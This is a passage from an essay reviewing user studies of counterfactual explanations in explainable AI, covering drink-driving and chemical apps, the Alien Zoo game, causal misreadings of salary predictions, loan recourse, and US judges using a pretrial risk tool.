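### Features with two values and features with sixty

The kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical, here with two values each, while weight, units and duration are continuous. In the testing phase, participants did best on gender, then stomach fullness, then units, and worst on weight and duration. All the improvement between the two phases came from the categorical features, whichever explanation participants had read.

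Warren and colleagues think this depends on how many values a person has to keep track of. Duration had 60 different values in the materials and weight had 36. They rule out the idea that people learn best about features they can change, because gender was the easiest feature even though people at a bar can't change it. They advise developers to build explanations on categorical features when these would work as well as continuous ones, which no algorithm did at the time. A loan applicant might follow "change your credit score from bad to good" more easily than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6".

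The way the experimenters chose the cases may have exaggerated the difference. They took random drinkers, varied one feature of each, and used only those for whom some change to that feature flipped the app's decision. The same drinks give a woman a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight, so changing the drinker's gender could flip the decision only for a woman over the limit or a man under it. Each question specified which feature to consider, so anyone who noticed that the women in the gender questions were always over the limit and the men always under it could answer all eight of those test questions correctly. The same method works for full and empty stomachs, but not for weight, because a drinker of 75 kg may be over or under the limit depending on the other features.

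People probably learn more easily about two-valued features, but real decisions don't depend only on such features. The advice to use categorical features in explanations is also hard to follow when nobody can change those features. In lending, the amounts people can most easily adjust are continuous, and an explanation might work better if it gave a range of acceptable values for them instead of a single value.

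### A domain people know and one they don't

Most adults know that drinking more makes a person more likely to be over the limit, so participants can do fairly well on SafeLimit without learning anything from its explanations. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, reports four experiments, carried out with Ruth Byrne, that addressed this by adding a second app, "ChemSafe", which decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe uses the same cases and numbers as SafeLimit but changes the labels. Units of alcohol become units of pH, and a full or empty stomach becomes a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50, whose effect on safety few people would know.

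Participants studied 16 cases with either counterfactual or causal explanations and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases. All the cases were hard because they fell between 0.06% and 0.09% blood alcohol, close to the legal limit of 0.08%. In two of the experiments the app's decisions were correct, and in the other two the experimenters had reversed all of them. The table shows how often participants' answers agreed with the app's.

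| Task | The app's decisions | Participants | Alcohol app | Chemical app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decision | Correct | 177 | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | Correct | 173 | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app's decision | Reversed | 184 | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision | Reversed | 186 | 43% | 53% |

When participants predicted the decisions of a correct app, they rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, for both alcohol and chemicals. The effect was moderate, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the other factors) of .11. But the groups given each type of explanation predicted equally well, with no trend toward a difference (p = .71). Familiarity had a larger effect than explanation type had on either measure, with a partial eta squared of .14 for accuracy. With chemicals,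 people got 56% right, or about nine cases out of 16, when guessing would give eight.

This is the same gap that Warren and colleagues found, but here participants gave ratings case by case, so it isn't just a result of asking for one overall verdict at the end. The explanations were less specific, though. Warren and colleagues' participants read that 3 units instead of 4 would have changed the result, while these participants read that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol" or, in the causal version, that she was under it "because she drank few units of alcohol". A reader can learn from either sentence that drinking more units is worse, but not where the decision boundary lies.

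This is a fair test of Byrne's theory because it isolates the effect of picturing two possibilities instead of one, and picturing two made no difference to predictions. It is less informative about the counterfactuals that lenders might send out, which include a specific number.

Celar and Byrne also did not include a group without explanations, because the earlier study had already compared both kinds of explanation with a control. We therefore can't tell from these four experiments whether either kind helped. People might have reached 66% and 56% just by looking at 16 cases and their outcomes.

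### When people decide for themselves

The second experiment with a correct app changed only the final task. Participants imagined that each new set of details was their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne expected counterfactual explanations to help more in this task, because people mostly use counterfactual thoughts to plan their own actions.

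Participants who had read counterfactuals made decisions that agreed with the app's more often. The effect was small (partial eta squared = .03) and only just reached significance. The preference for counterfactuals was weaker this time and just missed significance (p = .068). Celar and Byrne conclude that the gap between people's preference for counterfactuals and their accuracy closes when they make their own decisions, and that this eases the ethical concern.

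The average combines two opposite effects. People who read counterfactual explanations did better than those who read causal explanations, by about 15 percentage points, when the right answer was that the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, but worse, by about 8 points, when the right answer was over the limit or unsafe. Half the cases were of each kind, so the net gain is about 3.5 points, or half a case in 16. Counterfactual readers were ahead by more than 5 points on eight of the cases and behind on six, with no real difference on the other two.

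Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations mention it when the actual outcome was good ("would have been over the limit, if…"), and causal explanations mention it when the actual outcome was bad ("was over the limit, because…").

Because participants had only two possible answers, being right more often about people under the limit and wrong more often about people over it both mean answering "drive" more often. Participants who read counterfactual explanations were therefore more willing to drive, or to handle the chemical, in both situations, by about 15 points when it was safe and 8 points when it wasn't. The larger increase when it was safe means they were somewhat better at telling the two situations apart, but most of the change was a greater willingness to go ahead. An accuracy score counts taking a needless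 taxi and driving drunk as equal mistakes, which few people would accept.

The exclusions are another reason for caution. Celar and Byrne removed 85 of 258 people, or a third: 36 who failed attention or memory checks, and 49 who held strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. Removing people with strong views makes sense, because someone who would never drive after drinking gives the same answer every time and reveals nothing about the explanations. But Celar and Byrne asked about these views at the end, after people had seen the explanations. If one kind of explanation had made people stricter about drink-driving than the other, the exclusions would have removed different sorts of people from the two groups. There's no sign that this happened, but even a small difference between the groups could produce or erase an effect of half a case.

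None of this measures reliance, since participants had no advice from the app on the cases they decided.

### When the app is wrong

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne inverted the app's decisions, so that it reported drinkers who were under the limit as over it. They reversed the explanations to match, so participants might read that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk fewer units.

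People rated the explanations as far less helpful for the alcohol app than for the chemical app (partial eta squared of .34 and .40 in the two experiments, the largest effects in the series). Their agreement with the alcohol app fell to 42% and 43%, below what guessing would give, compared with 52% and 53% for the chemical app. People no longer preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, and the kind of explanation made no difference to agreement, whether they were predicting the app's decisions or making their own.

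Participants matched the inverted app's answers only 42% of the time, but they were right about the drinkers the other 58% of the time. This is because the app and the blood-alcohol formula gave opposite answers on these cases. Participants seem to have assumed that the app was meant to give correct answers, and used what they knew about alcohol. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, although they agreed with the app less often on alcohol.

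The participants therefore failed to show that they understood the model, because someone who had learned how the inverted app behaved would have scored well above 50%. Their answers did match common sense passably well.

It follows that the 66% for the correct alcohol app isn't pure model understanding either. A rough calculation can separate the two ingredients. Suppose that prior knowledge moves people's scores by *k* points towards the true answer, and that studying the cases moves them by *t* points towards the app's answer. With a correct app, both push the same way:

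50 + *k* + *t* = 66

With the inverted app, they pull against each other:

50 − *k* + *t* = 42

This gives *k* = 12 points for prior knowledge and *t* = 4 points for what people learned from the 16 explained cases. When people made their own decisions about driving, the same calculation gives 10 and 3. For the chemical app, prior knowledge added only 2 points in both tasks, as expected, and learning added 4 and 5.

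This calculation is crude because different people took part in each experiment, and participants may have stopped paying attention to an app that was obviously broken. Still, estimated learning was between 3 and 5 points in all four comparisons, which is less than one extra correct answer in 16. Participants learned so little that neither kind of explanation had much chance to outperform the other.

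### Learning by trying things out

Participants in these studies read about strangers and couldn't test their own ideas. Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues at Bielefeld University designed an online game that lets players do so. In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), each player looks after a pack of aliens called shubs and chooses which plants to feed them. A machine-learning model fitted to invented data determines how much the pack grows. Nobody knows beforehand what shubs eat, so prior knowledge can't affect the results as it could with alcohol. At intervals, players see their recent choices alongside a counterfactual, which is a different selection of plants that would have given a better result.

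In a first study, with data from 90 people, players who received counterfactuals did better than players who received no explanation. They also rated usability higher.

A further experiment compared the nearest counterfactuals with ones that resemble real data, which some developers prefer as more plausible. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that players learned more from the nearest ones. This counts against the developers' preference, and it also seems at odds with the larger edits that Delaney and colleagues' participants made to images. People may not learn most easily from the kind of explanation they produce themselves. Or players may have had no sense of which alien diets were plausible, since all were equally strange, and just found the closer example easier to compare with their own choice.

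In another experiment, which Kuhl describes in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023), players who received upward counterfactuals produced more aliens at some stage of the game than any other group. They were also better than players who received downward counterfactuals at telling relevant plants from irrelevant ones.

The sorting task is better evidence of understanding than the score, because a player can raise the score by copying. An upward counterfactual shows the player a better menu, which they can serve in the next round without knowing why it works. Similarly, a loan applicant can ask for £17,000 because the lender named that figure. That may be enough for her, but the figure wouldn't help someone else with their own application. The first Alien Zoo study also had no group with causal explanations, so it cannot show whether "your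 pack shrank because you left out this plant" would have worked as well.

### Other apps, other questions

Elsewhere the results are mixed. Xinyue Dai and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022), ran two experiments with 243 people, one on an app that forecasts grass growth on dairy farms and one on an equivalent app for an alien planet. People were more accurate at diagnosing whether a cause had been present, given the outcome, than at predicting the outcome from its causes.

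The participants understood the app equally well with counterfactuals about the past and with "prefactual" explanations of how things could be different in future. The tense may still matter to an applicant who wants recourse.

Dai and colleagues say that the two kinds of explanation "helped equally". According to Kuhl and colleagues' summary of the study in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, people who read plain descriptions of the outcome performed similarly to those who read explanations, and found the descriptions about as helpful. If so, participants neither learned more from counterfactuals nor liked them more, and the study is evidence against both parts of the usual finding.

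Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Its advice was explained with contrastive rules, which give the condition that led the app to advise one dose rather than another. Kuhl and colleagues count these as counterfactuals, while Warren and colleagues class them as rules. People who read the rules were better at identifying which feature had decided a case than people without explanations, and felt that they understood the system better. But Warren and colleagues report that they were no better at predicting the app's advice. How well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with any objective measure. This is probably the best evidence from outside Dublin for a gap between perceived and actual understanding, though contrastive rules are not quite the same as counterfactuals.

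Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people given counterfactual-style explanations learned somewhat more about a system's rules than people given none. Only people told why the system had acted as it did were consistently better across several measures, including how well they felt they understood it. They also liked their explanations more, and learned more from them, than people given counterfactual-style ones.

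How well people do also depends on the type of question. Lage and colleagues (2019), in work that Warren and colleagues review, asked people either to predict a system's recommendation from its inputs or to say whether the recommendation would change if one input changed. People took longer on the second question, found it harder and made more errors. A refused applicant has this second kind of question. The Dublin experiments used a prediction task, which may be the easier of the two, though participants still found it hard.

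### How much of the gap is real?

The claim that people like counterfactuals more than they learn from them rests on two findings: people clearly prefer counterfactuals, and their accuracy does not differ. The evidence for these findings is not equally strong.

People preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones when the app was correct. The preference was weaker when people made their own decisions and disappeared when the app was wrong. This is reassuring, because a preference that persisted even when the app was obviously wrong would be more dangerous. The preference may also have been absent among users of Dai and colleagues' farming app.

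Warren and colleagues did not find a difference in accuracy between the counterfactual and causal groups, but there may still be a small one. A rough 95% range for the counterfactual group's advantage runs from 1.5 points worse to about 6 points better. The order of the three groups (counterfactual, then causal, then control) was also fairly consistent across the 40 test items, which would be odd if the small advantage were pure noise. At best, counterfactuals teach lay people slightly more than causal explanations do. They do teach lay people something, judging by the comparison with the control group and the Alien Zoo results.

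The fear behind the claim was that people would falsely believe they knew how the system works. Celar and Byrne's data count somewhat against this. In all four experiments, participants were equally confident in their answers whether they had read counterfactual or causal explanations. People who found the counterfactuals more helpful did not think they could predict the app better. Van der Waa and colleagues' participants, however, believed they understood more than they could show.

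Counterfactuals may influence people's decisions even when they add little to their knowledge. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Trinity College Dublin, includes five experiments on risky choices where most people prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but a gamble to a certain loss. An AI system recommended the less usual option. People were more reluctant to take this advice from the AI than from a human expert, but they switched to the AI's option when the advice included a counterfactual. Dai interprets this as a sign that counterfactuals get people to consider alternatives, but it could equally be a sign that counterfactuals persuade people. Neither option is correct in choices like these, so we can't tell whether the participants were right to switch.

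*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) suggests, after focus groups in which dairy farmers tried out models that predict disease in their animals, that one reason for the mixed findings may be that researchers have been using counterfactuals for the wrong task. Most work on counterfactuals assumes a single decision and a single explanation, as when a bank refuses a loan, but a farmer sees predictions for many animals. The drink-driving participants were closer to the farmers' position. They read 16 or 40 separate explanations, each about one feature of one stranger, and had to work out for themselves what the strangers had in common.

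## Do people take a statement about the model for a fact about the world?

The drink-driving app in the previous section used a formula that estimates blood alcohol from what a person drank. Someone who read that John would have been under the limit with 3 units could conclude that drinking less lowers blood alcohol, and be right about both the app and John. Most models that lenders and employers use contain no such formula. Developers fit them to past cases, and the models pick up any feature that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome.

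### One wording, two claims

Suppose a model predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000 a year. Two claims about him sound much alike:

- The model would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.
- An office plant would raise Tom's salary.

Anyone with access to the model can check the claim about the prediction by changing one entry in Tom's data and running the model again. That doesn't test the claim about his salary, which depends on his employer.

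An invented firm with 100 staff shows how a counterfactual can be true of a model but not of the world. Of its 40 managers, 30 own an office plant, and 90% earn at least £30,000 whether or not they own one. Of the 60 other staff, 10 own a plant, and 20% earn that much, again regardless of whether they own one. So 29 of the 40 plant owners earn at least £30,000 (27 managers and 2 others), compared with 19 of the 60 people without a plant. A model that has data on plants but not on job titles will be more accurate if it predicts high salaries for plant owners, and the counterfactual about its prediction for Tom will be true. But if Tom isn't a manager and buys a plant, his chance of earning at least £30,000 stays at 20%.

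The outcome a model predicts can also be the cause of a feature, as when people rent penthouses because they already earn a lot. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) add that the techniques developers use to keep a model simple can drop a real cause or shrink its influence. A feature's absence from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't affect the real outcome.

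Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactual explanations describe a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", and that anyone can produce them without knowing what causes what. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* points out that a researcher could in theory test such an explanation by making the change it describes to the real object and seeing whether the object's true class changes. This is rarely possible with patients.

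People can easily mistake a statement about the model for one about the world because the two are worded so similarly. "The AI would have predicted that his salary was higher" differs by only a few words from "his salary would have been higher". *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) notes that the but-for idea of causation described earlier is prominent in both philosophy and psychology. A reader who thinks this way will read almost any counterfactual as a causal claim.

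### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn tested whether people make this mistake in two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, 93 people from the UK and Ireland read that their friend Tom wanted advice on raising his salary, and then considered nine features one at a time. These included things that plausibly affect pay (education, working in the private or public sector), things that plausibly don't (an office plant, a smart watch), and things people tend to buy once they are well paid (expensive clothes, a penthouse flat).

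A control group read nothing about AI. A prediction group read that an AI system used these features and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A counterfactual group read the same prediction and also, for each feature, that the AI would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had that feature. Everyone answered three questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with the feature to earn more, how confident they were of that, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation to measure causal belief, because a correlation between owning plants and high pay would not by itself be a reason for Tom to buy one.

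Participants who read counterfactuals were more willing than either of the other groups to recommend acting on the features (p < .001 for both comparisons). But they didn't rate the features as better predictors of salary than the prediction group did (p = .36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, and that stronger belief in the features' predictive power can't explain the change.

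The effect was small: the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers. They did not differ reliably on education and sector (p = .12), perhaps because people recommended those anyway. Ratings for the office plant were low in every group. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to recommend a plant, but hardly convinced them that it would work.

### A warning about correlation

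The second experiment used the same materials with 271 people, about half of whom also received a warning. Among those who received no warning, counterfactuals again increased willingness to recommend. The table gives the p-values for that question in both experiments.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction group against control | .74 | below .001 |
| Counterfactual group against prediction group | below .001 | .02 |
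| Counterfactual group against control | below .001 | below .001 |

These figures come from the appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint. The main text gives .02 for the comparison between the prediction and control groups, which appears to have been copied by mistake from the row below. If the appendix is right, people in the larger experiment became more willing to recommend a feature after learning only that an AI used it and what the AI had predicted for Tom.

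Participants saw the warning on its own page and again as a reminder before the questions. The counterfactual group read that "AI systems learn correlations in data", that a feature correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations also described correlations, not "which factors are actually causing higher salary". The prediction group's version left out the sentence on explanations, and the control group's version explained that correlation doesn't imply causation without mentioning AI.

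The warning made people who read counterfactuals less willing to recommend the features (p = .01), and they no longer differed reliably from people who had seen only the prediction (p = .63). They were still more willing than the control groups with and without a warning (p = .002 and p < .001, respectively). The warning made no reliable difference to the prediction group (p = .39). It therefore seems to have removed the added effect of the counterfactuals, but not the effect of hearing that an AI used these features.

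Ideally, a warning would lower people's ratings for the plant and not change those for the master's degree. Here ratings fell for almost all the features, so people may just have become more doubtful about everything.

Another study suggests that it helps to tell people what an explanation leaves out. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation didn't cover something participants wanted to know, they often filled the gap with their own assumptions without realising it. More explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct these assumptions. The researchers then built a chatbot that told people why the explanation could not answer their question before giving them one that could. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot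 made participants better at recognising conclusions that the explanation didn't support. The online study used feature attributions and charts of how the score varies with one feature, so it doesn't show that the approach works for counterfactuals.

### Was the inference unjustified?

Tešić and Hahn call the change in people's causal beliefs unjustified. A participant could defend herself by pointing out that correlation is some evidence of causation. Suppose she starts with a 10% belief that expensive clothes raise people's pay. If they do, the AI very probably uses them, say with a probability of 90%. If they don't, it may use them anyway because well-paid people buy them, say with a probability of 45%. Learning that the AI uses them should then raise her belief to

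(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 18%

So she should become somewhat more willing to recommend them. She might also recommend a plant that she thought unlikely to work, because little would be lost by trying it.

Tešić and Hahn partly answer this, because the prediction group also knew that the AI used the features. If the counterfactuals had given readers further evidence of correlation, their ratings of how well the features predict salary should have risen too, but they did not rise in either experiment. However, the groups were small enough that the experiments could have missed a modest difference. The groups also received different information as well as different wording, since the prediction group read that it did not know how important each feature was to the AI, while the counterfactual group learned that changing any one of them could reverse the prediction.

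The two questions also differed in scope. The one about prediction concerned employees in general, while the one about recommendations, like the counterfactuals, concerned Tom. The story may also have encouraged people to treat the AI as an adviser, because in it they found the AI "in your search for ways to help your friend". People normally assume that what they are told is relevant to the question they are trying to answer.

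Tešić and Hahn assigned people to groups at random and replicated the result, so we can be fairly confident that adding these sentences made people more willing to recommend the features. We can't tell whether the "if" wording was responsible, because no group read the same information in another form. A sentence such as "the AI predicted a low salary because Tom doesn't own an office plant" might have had just as much effect.

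Some participants probably confused a statement about the model with a fact about the world, since a reminder that the AI had learned correlations lowered their ratings. Others may have lowered their ratings because they took the repeated reminder as a hint about how to answer. The word "unjustified" seems about right for the office plant but too strong for the expensive clothes.

Domain experts can also read too much causation into an explanation. For *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), Wan, Belo and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicted jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they already held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues argue that showing the feature drew attention to it and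 away from other relevant ones, so counsellors gave it too much causal weight.

### When the applicant acts on it

Tom's employer decides his salary, and the AI only predicts it. A lender's model makes the decision itself, so "we would have approved you at a higher income" is true of the lender as well as the model. But whatever the applicant does to earn more may also change other parts of her application.

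*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on recourse, separates two questions a refused applicant might ask: what led to the refusal, and how to improve the chances of approval in future. A counterfactual such as "you would have been approved if you had earned $10,000 more a year" answers the first question, but it is easy to mistake for an answer to the second.

Suppose the lender from the first section also subtracts 0.1 for each year under five that an applicant has spent in her current job. The applicant who earns 30 and asks for 20 has been in hers for five years, so she loses nothing and still scores −0.3. The lender tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 7.5 more. She finds a new job that pays exactly that and applies again. Her score is now

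0.04 × 37.5 − 0.10 × 20 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5

The lender refuses her again, by a wider margin. In her old job she could have borrowed 17. In the new one she can borrow only 15, although she earns a quarter more. She would need to earn 50 to borrow the full 20. The explanation gave her no warning of this. A counterfactual includes only what would have to change, so hers left out her time in the old job, which had not counted against her.

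The error can also go the other way. An applicant with the same income and request but only three years in his job scores −0.5 and learns that he needs to earn 12.5 more. If he stays two more years, the deduction disappears and a raise of 7.5 is enough.

### Hidden assumptions

These examples are based on *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), which identifies four assumptions behind using such explanations as advice.

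One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, asking for a raise or working more hours, and each affects the rest of the application differently. The applicant who changed jobs ran into this problem.

Another assumption is that the spread of the training data is the right scale for comparing changes. Two lenders with different data could then give the same applicant different advice. Neither lender's scale measures how much money, time or effort a change would take, which may differ greatly from one applicant to another.

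Lenders also have to assume that they can give advice about credit without considering the rest of a person's life. Someone offered a job with better health insurance shouldn't turn it down to protect her length of employment. A higher income may be worth pursuing for other reasons, even when the nearest counterfactual changes a different factor.

The remaining assumption has three parts, all about the model. The first is that the model stays the same, but lenders routinely retrain their models. The second is that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model might instead favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long does worse. The third is that the outcome is a simple yes or no. An applicant who wants a loan only at a low interest rate learns little from an explanation of how she could have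 got one at a high rate.

Barocas and colleagues don't think better algorithms can fix all of this. To give advice that suits the applicant's life, the lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, which she may prefer to keep private. If the lender instead gives her many counterfactuals to choose from, it will eventually reveal the model it wanted to keep secret.

### Choosing actions instead of inputs

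In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) propose searching for the actions that would lead to approval with the least effort, rather than for the nearest approved input. Their search takes the consequences of those actions into account.

In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

Her total is 200,000. In the nearest counterfactuals, she either earns $100,000 or has $30,000 in savings. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings. She is short by 25,000, so a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 is enough, compared with the $25,000 raise in the salary counterfactual.

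The general method needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations showing how each feature depends on the features that affect it, plus a remainder for whatever is particular to the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the remainder from the applicant's real data. Her balance is $2,500 more than 30% of her salary.
2. Set the feature she acts on to its new value. Her salary becomes $85,000.
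3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The algorithm then searches for the set of actions A that minimises

cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

where x is the applicant's current data, x_A is her data after the actions and their effects, and h is the lender's decision.

Karimi and colleagues also prove when a person can safely treat a counterfactual as a list of things to do. Changing only the features it mentions is guaranteed in general to lead to approval if and only if those features affect no others. Otherwise, the person may do more than she needs to, as in the savings example, or follow the recommendation and still fail. Their example of failure is a team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy. An explanation might recommend higher ground, but each 100 metres of altitude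 lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not change.

For the applicant who changed jobs, the lender should have modelled the job change itself, which raises her income to 37.5 and sets her years in the job to 0. It could then have calculated the score of −0.5 before she resigned, and suggested that she ask her existing employer for a raise.

The causal model is hard to get. The savings example assumes that the lender knows exactly how this applicant's savings respond to her pay, and that no unmeasured factor affects both. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, reports a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model. It also describes how a lender that knows which features affect which, but not by how much, can recommend actions that will probably work. Good advice therefore requires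 causal knowledge, even though part of the appeal of counterfactual explanations was that they needed none.

### What people do with recourse

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested how well people plan a new application when their circumstances include something the model ignores. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's CV showed up to five stars for each of four skills, and taking a course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as quickly as possible because the student was short of money.

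Some rejections came with a counterfactual and others with reason codes, a list of the features that had affected the decision most. Reason codes resemble the notices that US lenders must send after refusing credit. Barocas and colleagues point out that these notices can give a reason as vague as "length of residence", without specifying whether it was too long or too short.

Because of the timetable, directly following the explanation's course recommendations sometimes took three semesters when another selection would have taken two. Participants got about as many students accepted with reason codes as with counterfactuals, but when the timetable conflicted with the explanation, counterfactuals led to later acceptances than reason codes did. In their written comments, most participants said they focused on acceptance over speed when they had counterfactuals, and they more often considered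 both when they had reason codes.

In another experiment, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but the acceptances still came later when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so their preferences again predicted their performance poorly.

Participants may have accepted the delay out of caution, not because counterfactuals misled them. They earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful two-semester plan, 1 cent for a successful three-semester plan and nothing for a failure. Following a three-semester counterfactual guaranteed the 1 cent. Guessing at a faster plan paid better on average if it had more than a one in five chance of success, but a cautious person might still prefer the certain route, as might a real applicant who can't risk another refusal.

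The task also favored counterfactuals, because each course improved one skill and left the others unchanged. Taking a course could not set a student back the way changing jobs set back the applicant.

Preference studies suggest that people don't choose between counterfactuals only by how small the change is. In a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual chosen by distance in only 64% of cases. The researchers then based a two-stage model of how people choose on a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. The model predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy, but it needs testing on new people.

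*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews other user studies and reports that people generally find counterfactual-style explanations easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after a bad outcome. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit their needs may be worse than a list. People also prefer personal plans to generic ones, and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences. A lender could therefore ask an applicant whether she would rather borrow less or wait before choosing which counterfactual to give her. The lender would need much less information than a full account of her life, although she may not think of everything that matters.

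In Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, the model stayed the same between the rejection and the new application, so the advice in a counterfactual always remained valid. A real applicant may spend a year raising her income and find that the lender has retrained its model. The experiments don't show whether she would have taken "we would have approved you" as a promise. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat it as one, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Such a rule would protect an applicant who got a raise in the same job. It is less clear what the lender would owe the applicant who earned the extra 7.5 by changing jobs, since she did not keep everything else the same and nobody had told her that she needed to.

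## Why did judges misread counterfactual explanations and then ignore them?

A judge who receives a counterfactual about a defendant, unlike a refused loan applicant, mainly needs to know how much weight to give the software's advice. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help with this by showing them to eight sitting US judges who were deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

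The researchers thought counterfactuals could help judges in several ways. If a "high risk" label depended on one felony conviction, a judge might ask what the conviction was for, and worry less if the crime was not violent. If small changes to a defendant's record changed the advice, a judge might trust the advice less. But the judges at first mistook the counterfactuals for new information about the defendant, and they ignored them after the researchers corrected the mistake.

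### The Public Safety Assessment

Within days of an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant without conditions, release them under conditions such as a curfew, or keep them in jail until trial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that court staff most often estimated that these hearings last five minutes. Eleven states, and 228 counties in other states, use a scoring tool to help judges decide.

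The judges in the study all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) lists the tool's nine risk factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

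The tool weights each factor and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a high risk of arrest for a new violent crime.

A matrix then turns the two scores into a recommendation, which judges are free to reject. The flag or the type of charge can change the recommendation. New Jersey's matrix recommends release on a promise to return for defendants with the lowest score on both, and detention for anyone who scores 6 for failure to appear. The scoring is the same everywhere, but local officials choose the recommendation for each cell, so two counties can give different advice about the same scores. DeMichele and colleagues note that the tool's newer guidelines no longer include a recommendation to detain, but the study used a matrix like New Jersey's.

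Yacoby and colleagues replaced the usual coloured grid with a list of six release options, from A (least restrictive) to F. Option B, for example, meant a monthly phone call and court date reminders, and option E included electronic monitoring or home detention.

To find the counterfactuals, they didn't need a search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. With nine factors, a computer can try every combination. They kept those that were internally consistent, differed from the real defendant by a single change, and led to a different recommendation. One defendant, for whom the tool recommended option A, had these two among his counterfactuals:

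| Single change to the defendant's record | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| One more failure to appear | B instead of A |
| One more pending charge | C instead of A |

The judges' screens showed such changes as numbered options in a red box. A second red box showed any changes that would have made the recommendation less restrictive.

### Thinking aloud

The eight judges had served for between 3 and 26.5 years, or 16.4 on average. Four from a state in the Mountain region took part in the first round, and four from a south-western state took part in the second. Each met the researchers on Zoom for about an hour and worked through 4.4 cases on average, or roughly 35 in all.

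The researchers built the cases from the records of real defendants in an Iowa county, with invented names, races and dates of birth. For each case, the judge read the charge, the risk factors and the recommendation, then talked through the decision and made it. After seeing the counterfactuals, the judge said whether to revise the decision, and why.

Before starting, everyone had a short tutorial and answered comprehension questions, such as what the tool would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. After the first round went badly, the researchers added a live presentation with concrete suggestions for using the counterfactuals. For a defendant aged 22 or 23, for instance, a judge could use the counterfactual about age to adjust the recommendation according to how much they thought age should matter. The judges also had to explain counterfactuals back to the researchers,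 and nearly all did it well.

### Taking the hypothetical for a fact

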